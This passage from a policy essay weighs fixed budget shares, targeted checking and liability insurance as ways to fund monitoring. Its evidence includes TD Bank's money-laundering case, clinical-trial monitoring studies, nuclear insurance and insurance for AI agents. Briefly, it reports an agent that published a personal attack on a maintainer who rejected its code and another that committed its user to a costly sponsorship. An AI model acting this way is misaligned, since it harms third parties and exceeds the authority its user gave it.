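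This much uncertainty is the best argument for a fixed share, since a regulator could require one without settling any of these questions. But the regulator would still have to choose the share. The share most banks already spend will be too high if Pol is right and could be too low if deterrence is strong.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to money-laundering conspiracy and related offences. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", expecting every department to spend no more than it had the year before. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 percent. In 2019 the head of the programme mentioned the bank's "historical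 underspend" in an email to a senior executive, but the budget stayed essentially flat.

The bank's monitoring software checked payments against a set of rules and sent suspicious ones to an analyst. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no rules and removed at least nine. In 2019, executives looking for savings postponed two projects to improve the monitoring, and the bank never completed either.

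Most payments never went through the monitoring software. After about 2011 it skipped domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and several other kinds of transaction. Staff proposed closing this gap several times, without success. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank failed to monitor 92 percent of its transactions by number and 74 percent by value, a total of $18.3 trillion. Much of this money was low-risk, so the total doesn't measure the harm.

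Exposure also grew as the bank added services. In 2017 it introduced Zelle, which lets people send each other money by phone, and customers later transferred more than $75 billion through it. The bank didn't screen these payments until 2020, when it added them to two existing rules for wire transfers. Those rules flagged a personal account only if more than $10,000 came in or $9,000 went out within five days. The bank already limited a customer's Zelle payments to $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules caught almost nothing.

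Three criminal networks moved about $671 million through TD Bank. One man moved $474 million of it, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day. He gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards to keep the transactions moving. He had tried many banks and told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive procedures. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), the bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four government bodies, including over $1.8 billion to the Department of Justice.

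Supporters of a fixed share could cite this case, because TD held its budget flat in dollars rather than as a percentage. But the bank tried to hold every department's spending flat, so a fixed share of its costs might have produced the same flat budget. A fixed share of profit would have grown by 26 percent. If the cost of checking a transaction stayed the same, the bank could then have monitored about 10 percent of its transactions instead of 8.

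TD also allocated its compliance money badly. A larger budget would have achieved little if managers had still left whole categories of payment unmonitored. US law already required the bank to match its controls to the risks of its customers and products, and outside examiners and consultants repeatedly found that it hadn't. A required share of costs would have been simpler for them to check, but the bank could have met it with most of the gaps still open.

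### Percentage pledges for AI safety

AI researchers and companies have also proposed fixed shares, though for research rather than monitoring. In May 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, so a third would have been a very large increase.

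The proposal had no legal force, and no major AI company is known to have adopted it. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company was following it, because companies don't publish their safety spending on a common definition. Separating safety from other work would probably be even harder than separating compliance from operations at a bank. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count all of that research as safety spending.

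OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on superalignment, meaning how to keep AI systems much more capable than people under human control. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. If the company's computing later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing 20 percent.

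A fixed share is supposed to protect safety spending from this kind of pressure, but nothing made OpenAI's pledge binding. Outsiders couldn't check it, because the company published neither its total computing power nor how much the team used, and the company faced no penalty for falling short. Its rivals had made no matching promise, so it couldn't use the processors it gave the team to compete with them.

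Neither percentage would be a suitable budget for monitoring agents, because a company could spend a third of its research budget on safety and still have nobody watching the agents it runs. OpenAI's 2026 monitoring overhead is also about 20 percent, but it is unrelated to the 20 percent in the company's pledge.

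## The targeting view: clinical trials and what extra checking adds

A fixed share determines how much an operator spends on monitoring, but not what it checks. Supporters of the targeting view think what an operator checks matters more than how much it spends. If a few items carry most of the danger, an operator can prevent most of the harm cheaply by checking those items, or waste a large budget checking items that hardly matter.

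Suppose a study produces 10,000 data items, and 1 percent of them are wrong. An error in any of 500 important items would cause $1,000 of harm, while an error in any other item would cause $10. Checking an item costs $2 and always reveals any error in it.

| What the operator checks | Cost | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 items | $20,000 | $5,950 |
| The 500 important items | $1,000 | $5,000 |
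| 500 items chosen at random | $1,000 | About $300 |

The operator prevents about 17 times as much harm with the same $1,000 by checking the important items. Checking everything else costs another $19,000 and prevents only $950 more in harm.

An operator who targets spending by ranking checks on the harm each prevents per dollar still has to set the total budget, for example by stopping at break-even. But when most of the benefit comes from the first few checks, a mistake about where to stop does less damage.

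Clinical trials provide the best evidence for this view, because researchers have randomly assigned hospitals to heavier or lighter monitoring and compared the results. The figures for aviation, nuclear power and banking come from records and estimates instead.

### How a sponsor monitors a trial

The sponsor of a trial, usually a drug company or a university, is responsible for how each participating hospital, or site, runs the trial. It sends monitors to visit the sites or hires a contractor to do so. At a visit, the monitor confirms that the patients exist, signed consent forms and met the conditions for joining. The monitor also checks that staff reported every serious adverse event, such as a death or an unplanned hospital stay. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* explains that these visits became standard in industry trials from the 1990s,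 after well-known cases of data fraud.

Source data verification can take up much of a visit. Hospital staff copy information from a patient's medical records onto a trial form, and the monitor compares the two. If the blood pressure is 140 in the records but 104 on the form, the monitor asks the staff to correct the form. Under full verification, the monitor checks every item on every patient's form.

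Statisticians can also check the combined data from all the sites without leaving the office. They look for missing values, errors in procedure and signs of fraud. If one site's measurements are consistently higher than the other sites', its equipment may need adjusting. *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches in randomised controlled trials* describes these central checks as relatively cheap. But the checks cover only what the sites have entered, so they can miss a serious event that nobody reported.

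The case for targeting is strong in clinical trials because most copying errors do little harm. A trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who don't, and random errors tend to affect both groups alike. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* notes that such errors cause almost no bias in a large enough randomised trial. A site that enrols unsuitable patients or fails to report side effects can do much more damage.

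### The share of a trial's cost

Published estimates of monitoring range from 9 to 30 percent of a trial's budget, but they cover different activities. The best-supported figures come from *Examination of Clinical Trial Costs and Barriers for Drug Development*, a report for the US health department by Sertkaya, Birkenbach and colleagues. They used cost data from Medidata, which supplies software for trials, and found that site monitoring of all kinds took 9 to 14 percent of the budget.

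The most widely quoted figure is higher, even though it covers only source data verification. Several papers, including *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023), put verification at up to 25 percent of the budget. Klatte (2022), in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*, cites a 2009 paper by Funning for this figure. Duke University's *Improving the Implementation of Risk-Based Monitoring Approaches of Clinical Investigations* (2019), which summarizes a workshop backed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes a similar figure to "one calculation". Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, give up to 30 percent, again from earlier papers. None of these later works measured the share.

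Verification is only one part of site monitoring, so it can't typically account for 25 percent of a trial's cost if all site monitoring accounts for 14 percent or less. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* gives a median cost of $19 million for the main trials behind a US drug approval. For a trial of that cost, site monitoring at 9 to 14 percent would cost $1.7 million to $2.7 million, while verification alone at 25 percent would cost $4.8 million.

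A sponsor can't save more than it spends on verification, so lower estimates of that spending mean smaller possible savings. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that reducing verification would save at most about $200,000 per trial, or roughly 1 percent of the cost of mid-stage and late-stage trials.

### Intensive against risk-adapted monitoring

The largest direct comparison is the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017). The researchers randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either intensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Intensive monitoring meant verifying all the data for every patient, while the amount of checking in risk-adapted monitoring depended on the trial and the site.

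In intermediate-risk trials, a monitor first visited each risk-adapted site after it had recruited one or two patients, and judged whether it had noticeable problems. Sites with problems then generally received at least three visits a year, and monitors verified key data for at least half of their patients. Other sites generally received at least one visit a year, and monitors verified key data for at least a fifth of their patients. At every site, the monitor also verified all the data for one patient, to catch systematic errors. In low-risk trials, each site received a single visit.

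Independent auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites, without knowing which method each site had received. They counted major problems that monitoring had not fixed. After the researchers allowed for differences between trials and sites, the two methods gave almost the same result. Intensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site and, given the statistical uncertainty, could have reduced the share of patients with a major problem by at most 8.2 percentage points.

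The auditors found a major problem in 62 percent of patients, although the researchers had expected 5 to 10 percent. Many of these problems were less alarming than "major" suggests. Of 292 problems with consent, for example, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature. Others arose because the trials' rules were complicated or ambiguous. Neither kind of monitoring seemed to prevent problems, since sites did no better with later patients than with earlier ones. Some of these sponsors would probably have gained more by simplifying the rules before the trial than by paying for more checks.

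The French OPTIMON study, whose results Klatte reports, was less favourable to targeting. It randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies to intensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Major problems remained for 40 percent of patients under risk-adapted monitoring and 34 percent under intensive monitoring. The researchers had set in advance an acceptable relative difference of up to 11 percent. They estimated the difference at 8 percent, but it could have been as high as 22 percent, so they could not show that the cheaper method was as good. They analysed only 759 patients, although the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies* lists a planned 1,800. Intensive monitoring cost 3.4 times as much in travel and monitors' time.

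| Patients with a major problem remaining | ADAMON, intensive | ADAMON, risk-adapted | OPTIMON, intensive | OPTIMON, risk-adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 64% | 59% | 34% | 40% |
| Consent | 16% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Eligibility | 22% | 19% | 6% | 12% |

In OPTIMON, the risk-adapted sites had twice the rate of eligibility problems but a lower rate of consent problems. The cheaper method used at those sites specifically targeted consent, with a specially designed procedure for checking the forms remotely. Eligibility is harder to check remotely because the evidence is usually in the hospital's records. But ADAMON found no such weakness on eligibility, and OPTIMON was small enough that chance could explain some of these differences.

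Klatte also led *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers eight studies, of which only ADAMON and OPTIMON compared intensive with risk-adapted monitoring. Their combined results suggest that patients under risk-adapted monitoring were 3 percent more likely to have a major problem remaining, but the plausible range is from 19 percent less likely to 33 percent more likely. Cochrane is moderately certain that risk-adapted monitoring is no worse. The average supports that conclusion, but a 33 percent increase would matter a great deal in a trial where the remaining problems were dangerous.

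### What extra checking found

Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020) tested the value of site visits more directly in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*. They studied 4,371 patients at 196 sites in 34 countries, all part of START, a trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. Every site had central checks and staff who reviewed their own records, and a randomly chosen half of the sites also received yearly visits.

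Monitoring found major problems for 6.4 percent of patients at the visited sites and 3.8 percent at the others. The visits cost about $2 million (including $790,000 for international travel), or roughly $37,000 for each additional patient found to have a major problem. The visits revealed no fraud, and staff who followed up the consent problems found no patient who had joined without proper consent. But monitoring found 12 ineligible patients at the visited sites and only one at the others. As in OPTIMON, less on-site checking seems to have left more eligibility problems undiscovered.

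Full verification also changes very little of the data. Sheetz and colleagues (2014) found that it led to corrections in only 1.1 percent of the data, critical and non-critical items combined. More recently, a trial of COVID-19 treatments called I-SPY COVID ran without verification during the pandemic, but one of its funders later required verification for 333 of the 1,111 patients. Abbasi and colleagues report that this took 61,073 hours, cost $6.1 million and changed 0.36 percent of the data fields checked, which is almost $5,000 per changed field. The changes moved the recorded day of recovery for nine patients and added two adverse events, but altered none of the trial's conclusions.

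I-SPY COVID had other protections, which probably left less for verification to find. Staff completed a short checklist for each patient every day, and intensive care doctors met for about two hours a week to review every death and serious adverse event. A trial that dropped verification without adding such measures might do worse. Verification also took place after treatment ended, so it could not have protected anyone during the trial.

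*Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* compares the errors left after risk-based and traditional monitoring in four large trials. Overall, 0.40 percent of the data were wrong under risk-based monitoring and 0.37 percent under traditional monitoring. For the data that mattered most in judging whether the treatment worked, the rates were 0.15 and 0.28 percent. Targeting should produce this pattern of slightly more errors in total but fewer in the important items. But with only four trials, differences between the trials could explain some of the result.

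### Why targeting may not save money

Fougerou-Leurent and colleagues (2019) compared full with targeted verification on the same 126 patients in six French-run studies. Targeted verification covered consent, eligibility, the main outcome, serious adverse events and a few other key items. It left errors in 0.78 percent of the key data and cut the monitors' time from 317 hours to 140, which saved €5,841. However, checking less at the sites can create more work elsewhere.

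But data managers then had to deal with errors that monitors would previously have corrected. They sent the sites an average of 132 queries per study, up from 34. At an assumed 30 minutes per query, the extra 587 queries cost €8,922, so targeting increased the total cost by €3,081. If each query had taken less than about 20 minutes, targeting would have saved money.

Few of the extra queries concerned important data. Queries about key items rose from an average of 5 per study to 13, a difference that could be due to chance. The sponsor had stopped verifying the less important data but was still paying people to chase errors in it. It could have avoided much of the extra cost by targeting the queries too.

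Duke University reports that one contractor also saved less than it expected at first, partly because adding new tools to the old system did not make the work more efficient. In a 2016 survey, trial sites reported more work under risk-based monitoring and no improvement in data quality or patient safety. The cost comparisons in ADAMON and OPTIMON leave out extra work at the coordinating centres, so they may be too favourable.

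### What the experiments could miss

Some evidence suggests that intensive monitoring makes serious adverse events more likely to be reported eventually. ADAMON's auditors found 290 such events that staff had reported late or not at all. Staff had never reported 31 percent of those at the risk-adapted sites and 18 percent of those at the intensively monitored sites, or about 5.8 and 3.0 unreported events per 100 audited patients. The researchers did not plan this comparison as a main test, and it does not adjust for differences between trials. But unreported harm is one of the most important things for monitoring to catch, and differences in it can be hard to see in a count of all major problems.

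The experiments are also too small to reveal much about fraud. About 98 sites received visits in START. If staff falsify data at one site in 100, a group of that size has a 37 percent chance of containing no such site. Finding no fraud is therefore weak evidence that visits aren't needed to prevent it. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials because its risk-adapted method would have required almost as much monitoring for them as the intensive method.

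Targeting reduces how many records a monitor reads, but the site still has to keep them all. In 53 cases, ADAMON's auditors could not fully verify that a patient had been eligible, and a government inspector would have the same difficulty. Participants at the Duke workshop advised sponsors to record how they decided whether to act on each central warning. Without this record, an inspector can't tell a deliberate decision not to investigate from an oversight.

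### What the rules require and who follows them

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, sets the main international standard for running trials. According to *Monitoring in practice*, the ICH's 2016 guideline, E6(R2), advised sponsors to take "a systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach". It also allowed them to rely on central monitoring alone if they could justify it.

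The current version, E6(R3), came out in 2025 and goes further. ICON, a company that runs trials for sponsors, explains in *Where monitoring models are heading* that a monitoring plan now has to focus on "critical to quality" factors, which are the specific risks to patients' safety and to the reliability of the results. Sponsors have to identify these risks for each trial, review data centrally throughout, and add site visits in proportion to the risk. The guideline does not set a monitoring budget or a percentage of data to verify.

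ICON also reports a 2026 survey by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, in which 75 percent of large sponsors and 51 percent of small ones had fully or partly adopted central and risk-based monitoring. But 43 percent of respondents were still piloting these methods or had adopted them only in part, so the share that had fully adopted them was much lower.

Adoption does not necessarily lower spending. Respondents to the Tufts survey reported fewer visits to low-risk sites but longer and more frequent visits to high-risk ones. ICON describes this as redistributing monitoring rather than reducing it. ICON sells monitoring services, so it has a reason to prefer that description, but the visit pattern supports it.

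### Knowing where to look

A sponsor can direct its visits well only if it can tell which sites are likely to have problems. In one large international trial, Knott and colleagues (2015) visited 12 sites that statistical checks had flagged and nine that the checks had not. Monitors found major problems at 11 of the flagged sites and only two of the others.

The TEMPER study found a much smaller difference. In three British cancer trials, it paired 42 visits to flagged sites with visits to similar unflagged sites. Klatte reports that monitors found new major problems on 88 percent of visits to flagged sites and 81 percent of the others. Many of these problems arose because patients had not signed a new consent form after the information about side effects changed. When the researchers left out these consent problems, an exclusion planned before the first analysis, the figures were 86 and 60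 percent. Only three of the warning signs they tested predicted problems across all three trials.

Random samples can help with problems that nobody anticipated. If a problem affects a share *s* of a site's patients, the chance that a full check of *n* randomly chosen patients includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Checking five patients gives an 83 percent chance of finding at least one case of a misunderstanding that affects 30 percent of patients, but only a 5 percent chance for a problem that affects one patient in 100. Monitors in Basel who used the ADAMON method still worried about missing systematic errors because they visited so rarely, according to *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*.

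Targeting therefore works best when the operator knows in advance which items are risky. Trial sponsors usually do, because they define the eligibility rules, the main outcome and the serious events before the first patient joins. Without that knowledge, an operator can sample at random, but a small sample will probably miss a rare, very damaging event. Companies that screen AI traffic in two stages also need to know what is risky, because a dangerous action that the cheap first scan misses never reaches the more expensive second one.

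## The liability view: make whoever causes the harm pay, and let them set the budget

Operators, such as trial sponsors, usually know more about their own weak points than a regulator does, so the liability view leaves the monitoring budget to them. If an operator has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will look for the cheapest combination of monitoring and accidents, and no official has to estimate the expected loss or choose a percentage.

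Let *L*(*z*) be the operator's own expected loss after it spends *z* on monitoring. Outsiders lose γ times as much, and *u* is the share of their loss that the operator never pays for. The operator then minimises

*z* + [1 + (1 − *u*)γ]·*L*(*z*)

When *u* is zero, the operator's cost becomes *z* + (1 + γ)·*L*(*z*), which is the total cost to everyone. The budget that minimizes the operator's cost therefore also minimizes society's.

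In the earlier example, where γ is 9, the company refused a $40,000 scan because it would save the company itself only $25,000. If the company has to compensate outsiders in full, the scan saves it $250,000. The company then buys that scan and the second one, which still saves more than it costs, but skips the human re-reading. It spends $70,000 in total, which is the best amount overall, and nobody outside the company has to know the detection rates to get this result.

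Making the company pay only part of outsiders' losses can still lead it to buy the most productive monitoring, but may not be enough for the rest. The company will buy the first scan if it expects to pay at least 7 percent of those losses, but the second only if it expects to pay at least 72 percent.

The argument works best under strict liability, where the operator pays whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, the more common rule in US accident law, the operator pays only if it took too little care. A court then has to decide how much monitoring was enough, which the operator was supposed to decide under the liability view.

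### Shavell's conditions

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation on four considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Two usually favour liability. Operators tend to know more than regulators about their own risks and precautions, and courts have to act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. The other two favour regulation, because some operators can't pay for the harm they cause and some escape being sued. Shavell concluded that neither approach should be relied on alone.

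The first consideration favours liability, because an agent's operator knows what the agent may do and can see its records. The last two are more of a problem for it.

### The judgment-proof firm

A firm is judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm worth $10 million has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $10 million, so it expects to pay only $100,000 a year.

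If the first dollar of monitoring prevents $10 of harm, the simple model from the cost-benefit section gives a best budget of about $2.3 million a year, which leaves $1 million of expected harm. But that first dollar saves the firm only 10 cents, so the firm buys no monitoring. Raising damages from $1 billion to $2 billion would not change this, because the firm already can't pay $1 billion.

The firm may also stay in business when it shouldn't. Even with the best monitoring, the activity costs $3.3 million a year in monitoring and harm. If it earns less than that, society as a whole would be better off if the firm stopped, but the firm can still make a profit.

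*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews the research on this problem. When a firm near bankruptcy spends money on safety, some of that money would otherwise go to its victims after an accident. This makes monitoring cheaper for the firm, but in the example a dollar of monitoring still costs it 99 cents. The simple model also omits future profits and reputation, which give owners reasons to avoid bankruptcy. Still, Trout finds strong evidence of the problem in studies of environmental damage. One of these, Boomhower (2019), found that environmental outcomes improved after Texas tightened an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers.

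Trout tests whether AI developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that a company can insure. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups could not. It was unclear whether OpenAI could, because investors valued it at $300 billion but it was losing billions of dollars a year. Trout concludes that the race for market share distorts the leading developers' safety decisions at least as much as limited assets do. However, $20 billion is a limit on insurance rather than an estimate of harm. Many companies that run agents are also much smaller than the developers of the underlying models.

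### Harm that nobody sues over

Victims can't sue if they don't know who harmed them. If they identify the operator in only one case out of five, the operator expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm. In theory, a court could correct this by multiplying damages by five, but it would have to know how often operators go unidentified, and the operator would have to be able to pay the multiplied damages.

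Other harm is spread too thinly for any one victim to sue. If an agent wastes $3 worth of time for each of a million people, the total is $3 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $3. A class action can combine such claims if the victims can show a common cause. Trout gives the decline of American newsrooms as a case where even a class action would fail, because online advertising, changing business models and social media algorithms all contributed and no single company is clearly responsible.

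Liability can even discourage monitoring, because the records that help an operator catch an agent's mistakes can also help a victim prove a case. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to use as their main evidence the log of what the user and the agent did. An operator that expects this may keep fewer logs, unless the law counts missing records against it. Yao would make keeping adequate logs part of the standard of care.

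### The law on agents in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, victims of an agent's mistake mostly have to rely on ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which varies by state. California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law specifies how the user and the developer should divide the cost of the harm.

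Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. Its operator had given it wide freedom to write code and blog posts, and reportedly did not review the post. In a negligence case, the victim generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable. An operator can foresee that an unsupervised agent might publish something harmful, but not this particular post, so courts could reach different answers depending on how generally they describe the harm.

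In another case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros. Yao proposes that courts ask where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised, as they do when an employee goes off on private business. Until courts settle on a rule like this, an operator can't easily predict what share of the harm it will pay for.

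The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A person can claim for injury, property damage or loss of personal data caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

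The directive doesn't cover businesses' losses or purely financial ones. If an agent deleted a company's database, the company would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025 after member states failed to agree.

### How insurance could repair the incentive

Insurance can make a judgment-proof firm take large losses into account. Suppose the $10 million firm has to carry $1 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $10 million a year. If monitoring halves the chance of an accident, the premium falls by $5 million, so the firm has a reason to buy monitoring it would otherwise ignore. If it can't afford the premium even with good monitoring, it has to stop the activity.

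The law has to require this insurance, because a firm has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. The insurer also has to see how well the firm monitors. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the firm has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting customers, leaving them to pay part of each loss, and refusing cover to those without basic precautions.

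Trout collects cases where insurers reduced harm and cases where they didn't. Insurers competing for customers sometimes charge too little and ask few questions. They also fail to anticipate some risks. Before September 11, 2001, for example, they typically covered terrorism under commercial policies at no extra charge.

Cyber insurers have covered their total losses fairly well, but they struggle to price an individual company's safeguards. Critics expect the same of AI insurance. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size and sector would discourage the company from doing too much of a risky activity. That is true, but such a premium wouldn't fall when the company improved its monitoring, so it wouldn't help set the monitoring budget.

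Trout proposes requiring the most advanced developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes. A developer couldn't use its own insurance subsidiary, because that would put no outsider's money at risk. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, but cover much beyond $500 million would probably be unavailable. The developers would therefore have to form a jointly owned insurer, or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk.

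An insurer with a $2 billion limit still ignores harm above it. Trout thinks this matters little if the limit is high, because companies' safety efforts probably stop growing beyond some level of damage. In the simple model, how much the limit matters depends on how effective the monitoring is. For a $100 billion accident, the insurer would count only 2 percent of the harm. It would then give a monitor whose first dollar prevents $1,000 of harm 43 percent of its best budget, and would give nothing to one whose first dollar prevents $10.

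### Price-Anderson and American reactors

The United States has had compulsory liability insurance for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor owners take on all liability to the public up to a cap. After a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences, so victims generally don't have to prove carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of compensation:

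| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to another 5%, or about $750 million |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

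According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average annual premium for the first layer in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident exhausts the first. They would then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

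No accident has yet exhausted the first layer. The largest payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Fukushima caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If a similar accident happened at three American reactors, the industry's liability would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion, or about half the damage.

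The American Nuclear Society defends the system by arguing that a victim who wins a lawsuit may still be unable to collect. Without the pool, early claimants could use up a utility's assets and leave later ones with nothing. This is a strong argument for the pool, but not for the cap. NRC staff have written that, as far as they know, Congress never analysed the consequences of an accident or used a cost-benefit analysis to set the amounts.

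The pool also weakens the incentive that liability is supposed to create, because the owner responsible for an accident pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that owners therefore have no reason to consider the cost of hazards specific to their own plants. The economist Anthony Heyes likewise wrote in 2002 that the Act had largely removed individual operators' liability for damage beyond the site.

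If a reactor's owner cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, this prevents $2.5 million of expected harm a year but saves the owner only about $8,300 in expected retrospective premiums. The owner has other reasons to be careful, because an accident could destroy the reactor and end its income. The NRC also requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor.

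Pooling does give owners a reason to watch one another. If every reactor had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a very large accident each year, the owner of one reactor would expect to pay about $1.6 million a year for accidents at the other 94 and $17,000 for its own. Owners monitor each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island.

The insurers inspect plants too. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that the pool's engineers gather information for setting premiums and recommend ways to reduce the chance and size of losses. The insurers' interests differ somewhat from the public's. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) describes inspections aimed at workers' routine exposure, which had become a more realistic source of claims. The pool also has at most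 $500 million at stake per site, so it has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

It is hard to tell whether these inspections reduced risk. Trout reports that the insurers' safety surcharges correlate with NRC reports and with the industry institute's safety index. This suggests that the insurers can recognise a badly run plant, but not that they make it safer, since the NRC and the institute inspect the same plants. The surcharges are probably too small to change much by themselves, because adding 50 percent to a $1.1 million premium would cost a typical single-reactor owner less than 0.2 percent of revenue.

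The insurers seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was one per 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers had less reason to accept an optimistic estimate because their own money was at risk.

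### What agents' operators can buy

AI agents have no equivalent of Price-Anderson. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the insurance that operators can buy instead. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for agents, and the co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Many of them would gain from a larger market, but they describe the present one as small and underdeveloped.

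As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that don't mention AI but may cover its mistakes. Because insurers never priced this risk, a customer's premium doesn't depend on how well the customer monitors its agents.

Insurers have started to remove silent cover, meaning cover for AI harms that a policy provides only because it doesn't mention them. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such filings. An operator whose policy has an exclusion must pay for its agent's harm itself, which strengthens its incentive to monitor if it can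 afford to pay. If it can't, victims lose the insurance payout without the benefit of that stronger incentive.

Some companies sell explicit cover for AI, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. Separate policies pay up to $50 million for losses from problems such as an AI agent's false statements, leaked data or copyright infringement. AIUC certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers insurance alongside the certificate. Armilla, a Canadian company, sells cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's of London market, and the reinsurer Munich Re guarantees the performance of particular AI systems.

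A $50 million policy would improve the incentives of the company in the earlier example but not fully correct them. Suppose outsiders can collect only what the policy pays. Of the $500 million in possible losses, the company would then bear $50 million and its insurer another $50 million. If the insurer passes its full saving on to the company, the first scan saves the company $50,000 and costs $40,000, so it is worth buying. The second scan saves the company $8,000 and costs $30,000, so the company won't buy it, even though it would prevent $40,000 of harm.

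Trout and colleagues want insurers to require or reward independent audits and regular attempts to make an agent fail. The precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers helped found in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. In practice, certification became a condition for getting insurance, and building codes later required it for some products. Agents change much faster than electrical equipment, so an annual certificate could be outdated before it expires. Some standards therefore require quarterly tests.

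Insurers also worry that many agents could fail at once. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one faulty update could cause thousands of claims. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. This would protect insurers, but it would leave operators uninsured against the losses that are hardest for them to pay. Trout and colleagues think total cover for a large company could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

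### Pricing agents from records of their behaviour

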